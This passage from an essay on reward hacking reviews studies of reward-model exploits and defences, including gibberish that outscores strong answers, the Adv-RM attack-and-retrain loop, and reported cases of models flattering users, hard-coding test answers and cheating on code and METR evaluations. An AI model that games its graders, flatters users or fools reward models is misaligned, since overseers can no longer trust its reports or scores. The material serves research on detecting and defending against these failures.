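The KL penalty is much larger for some exploits than for others. If the starting model flatters the user in a fifth of its answers, a model that always flatters but otherwise answers as before has a KL divergence from it of log 5, or 1.6. For a habit that the starting model shows in one answer in a billion, the divergence is 20.7. The penalty therefore protects much better against bizarre text than against flattery or padding.

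In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) removed the penalty to see how bizarre a high-scoring answer could be. They had a language model write answers, replaced each word or word fragment with another according to a fixed random list, and gave the resulting gibberish to a reward model that had ranked first on a leading benchmark. They then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to raise the score. The average score rose from −18.15 to 43.78, while GPT-5's answers averaged 17.48. All 800 of the final gibberish texts outscored GPT-5's answer to the same request.

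Random gibberish scored −3.42 on average, so the reward model does not give high scores to nonsense in general. As with images, a search found errors that random noise did not. Ordinary training is unlikely to reach high-scoring gibberish, even with a weak penalty, because a language model learns only from answers it produces and almost never produces gibberish. The list of replacements made it possible to reach such text.

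### Training reward models on their own errors

Developers can respond as image researchers did, by searching for a model's errors and training it on them. The most direct way is to keep collecting human feedback. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes this as a game in which developers train a reward model on all the human feedback so far, train a language model to find the reward model's biggest exploit, collect feedback on the result and repeat. By Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting the training into k such rounds should add β × d × log k to the final gold score. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

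Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automated the search with a method called Adv-RM, which needs no new human labels:

1. Train a language model to write answers that the target reward model scores above average but a second reward model scores very low.
2. Pair each such answer with an ordinary good one, and mark the ordinary one as better.
3. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data and train the reward model again from scratch.
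4. Repeat the search against the new reward model.

The search worked on three leading reward models. Human judges confirmed that the higher-scoring answer was worse in 79 to 100 per cent of the sampled pairs, compared with 13 to 20 per cent for TextFooler's synonym swaps. One reward model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the request, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

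With a retrained reward model, language models kept improving for two to three times as many training steps. The best quality they reached rose only slightly in the test with a gold model, so the main benefit was a lower chance of training going wrong. The process took about three times as much computation as usual, and adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar. After two rounds the search no longer found errors, but the history of image defences suggests that a different search might find more.

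Tamber and colleagues tested several attacks and found that training against one often gave little protection from another. They combined four kinds of training, including PGD on word vectors and HotFlip's word swaps. This lowered the success rate of HotFlip attacks on a reward model from 95.3 to 64.7 per cent, but word swaps proposed by a language model still succeeded 97.0 per cent of the time, down from 99.3. Language models trained with the more robust reward model drifted less from their starting point. In one comparison, an AI judge preferred their answers 46.1 per cent of the time, preferred those from ordinary training 39.9 per cent of the time, and rated the rest as ties.

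Adv-RM can find an error only if the two reward models disagree. If both learned from people who like flattery, both will reward it. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences against such shared errors. These are the results for one language model, Llama-3.1-8B. "Flattery" is how often it gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed, and "gamed tests" is how often it cheated on the tests that checked its code.

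| Training | Flattery (%) | Helpfulness score | Gamed tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 44.8 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 79.2 | 56.9 |
| With a penalty on drift | 53.8 | 70.1 | 43.7 |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8 | 66.9 | 40.6 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6 | 72.8 | 36.4 |
| Reward model retrained on Beigi and colleagues' exploits | 43.1 | 70.4 | 32.3 |
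| Beigi and colleagues' full method | 36.4 | 78.6 | 18.4 |

The penalty on drift reduced both flattery and helpfulness. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that such a penalty acts much like stopping training early. Retraining on exploits did better, but the model still gamed the tests far more often than before reinforcement learning. The full method adds a classifier that recognises likely exploits and lowers their reward during training. It did best in its inventors' own tests, but I want to see it tested against a search designed to defeat it.

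Developers don't need a second reward model when a program or a known solution can establish the right answer. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trains one network to introduce errors into correct reasoning steps and another to detect them.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and Nishimori, 2026) applies the idea of a certificate to the reward model. Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely if it scores better than expected and less likely if it scores worse. The method calculates how far the reward model's weights would have to move to reverse that decision, and gives an answer less influence if a small change would be enough. This reduced exploitation in the paper's experiments, but a stable decision can still be wrong if the reward model learned the wrong preference.

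### Models that game their graders

Language models also increasingly learn from automatic graders, such as tests that their code has to pass. These graders have errors too. For example, a test may accept a program that hard-codes the expected answers instead of computing them.

Reinforcement learning seems to make models more likely to exploit such errors. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites a comparison of two related DeepSeek models. The model trained with reinforcement learning exploited flaws in 13.9 per cent of cases, compared with 0.6 per cent for the model trained without it. The survey treats this as suggestive evidence from one family of models and warns against pooling rates from different tests.

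The damage can be hard to see when a language model does the grading. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models that had learned to exploit a grader's biases got worse at the tasks they had trained on. Yet some lost almost no points on a general benchmark, possibly because its AI judge rewarded the same behaviours.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading models hard programming problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer instead of working it out, for example by searching the project's history for a published fix. Gui argues that models learn this shortcut in training environments that do leak answers. The attempts fit that explanation, but capable models may simply try every available route when a problem is hard.

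Gaming also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a person would need. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

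OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models may be far less likely than earlier models to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026).

Some apparent cheating depends on how the task is worded. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told GPT-6 Astra that a test would measure "your ability" to play chess, and the model used a chess program in all 20 attempts. When Hoang also defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out by its own reasoning, it used the program in none of five attempts. A model trained to use tools could reasonably have counted the chess program as part of its ability, so the first result alone doesn't show that it exploited an error in the test.
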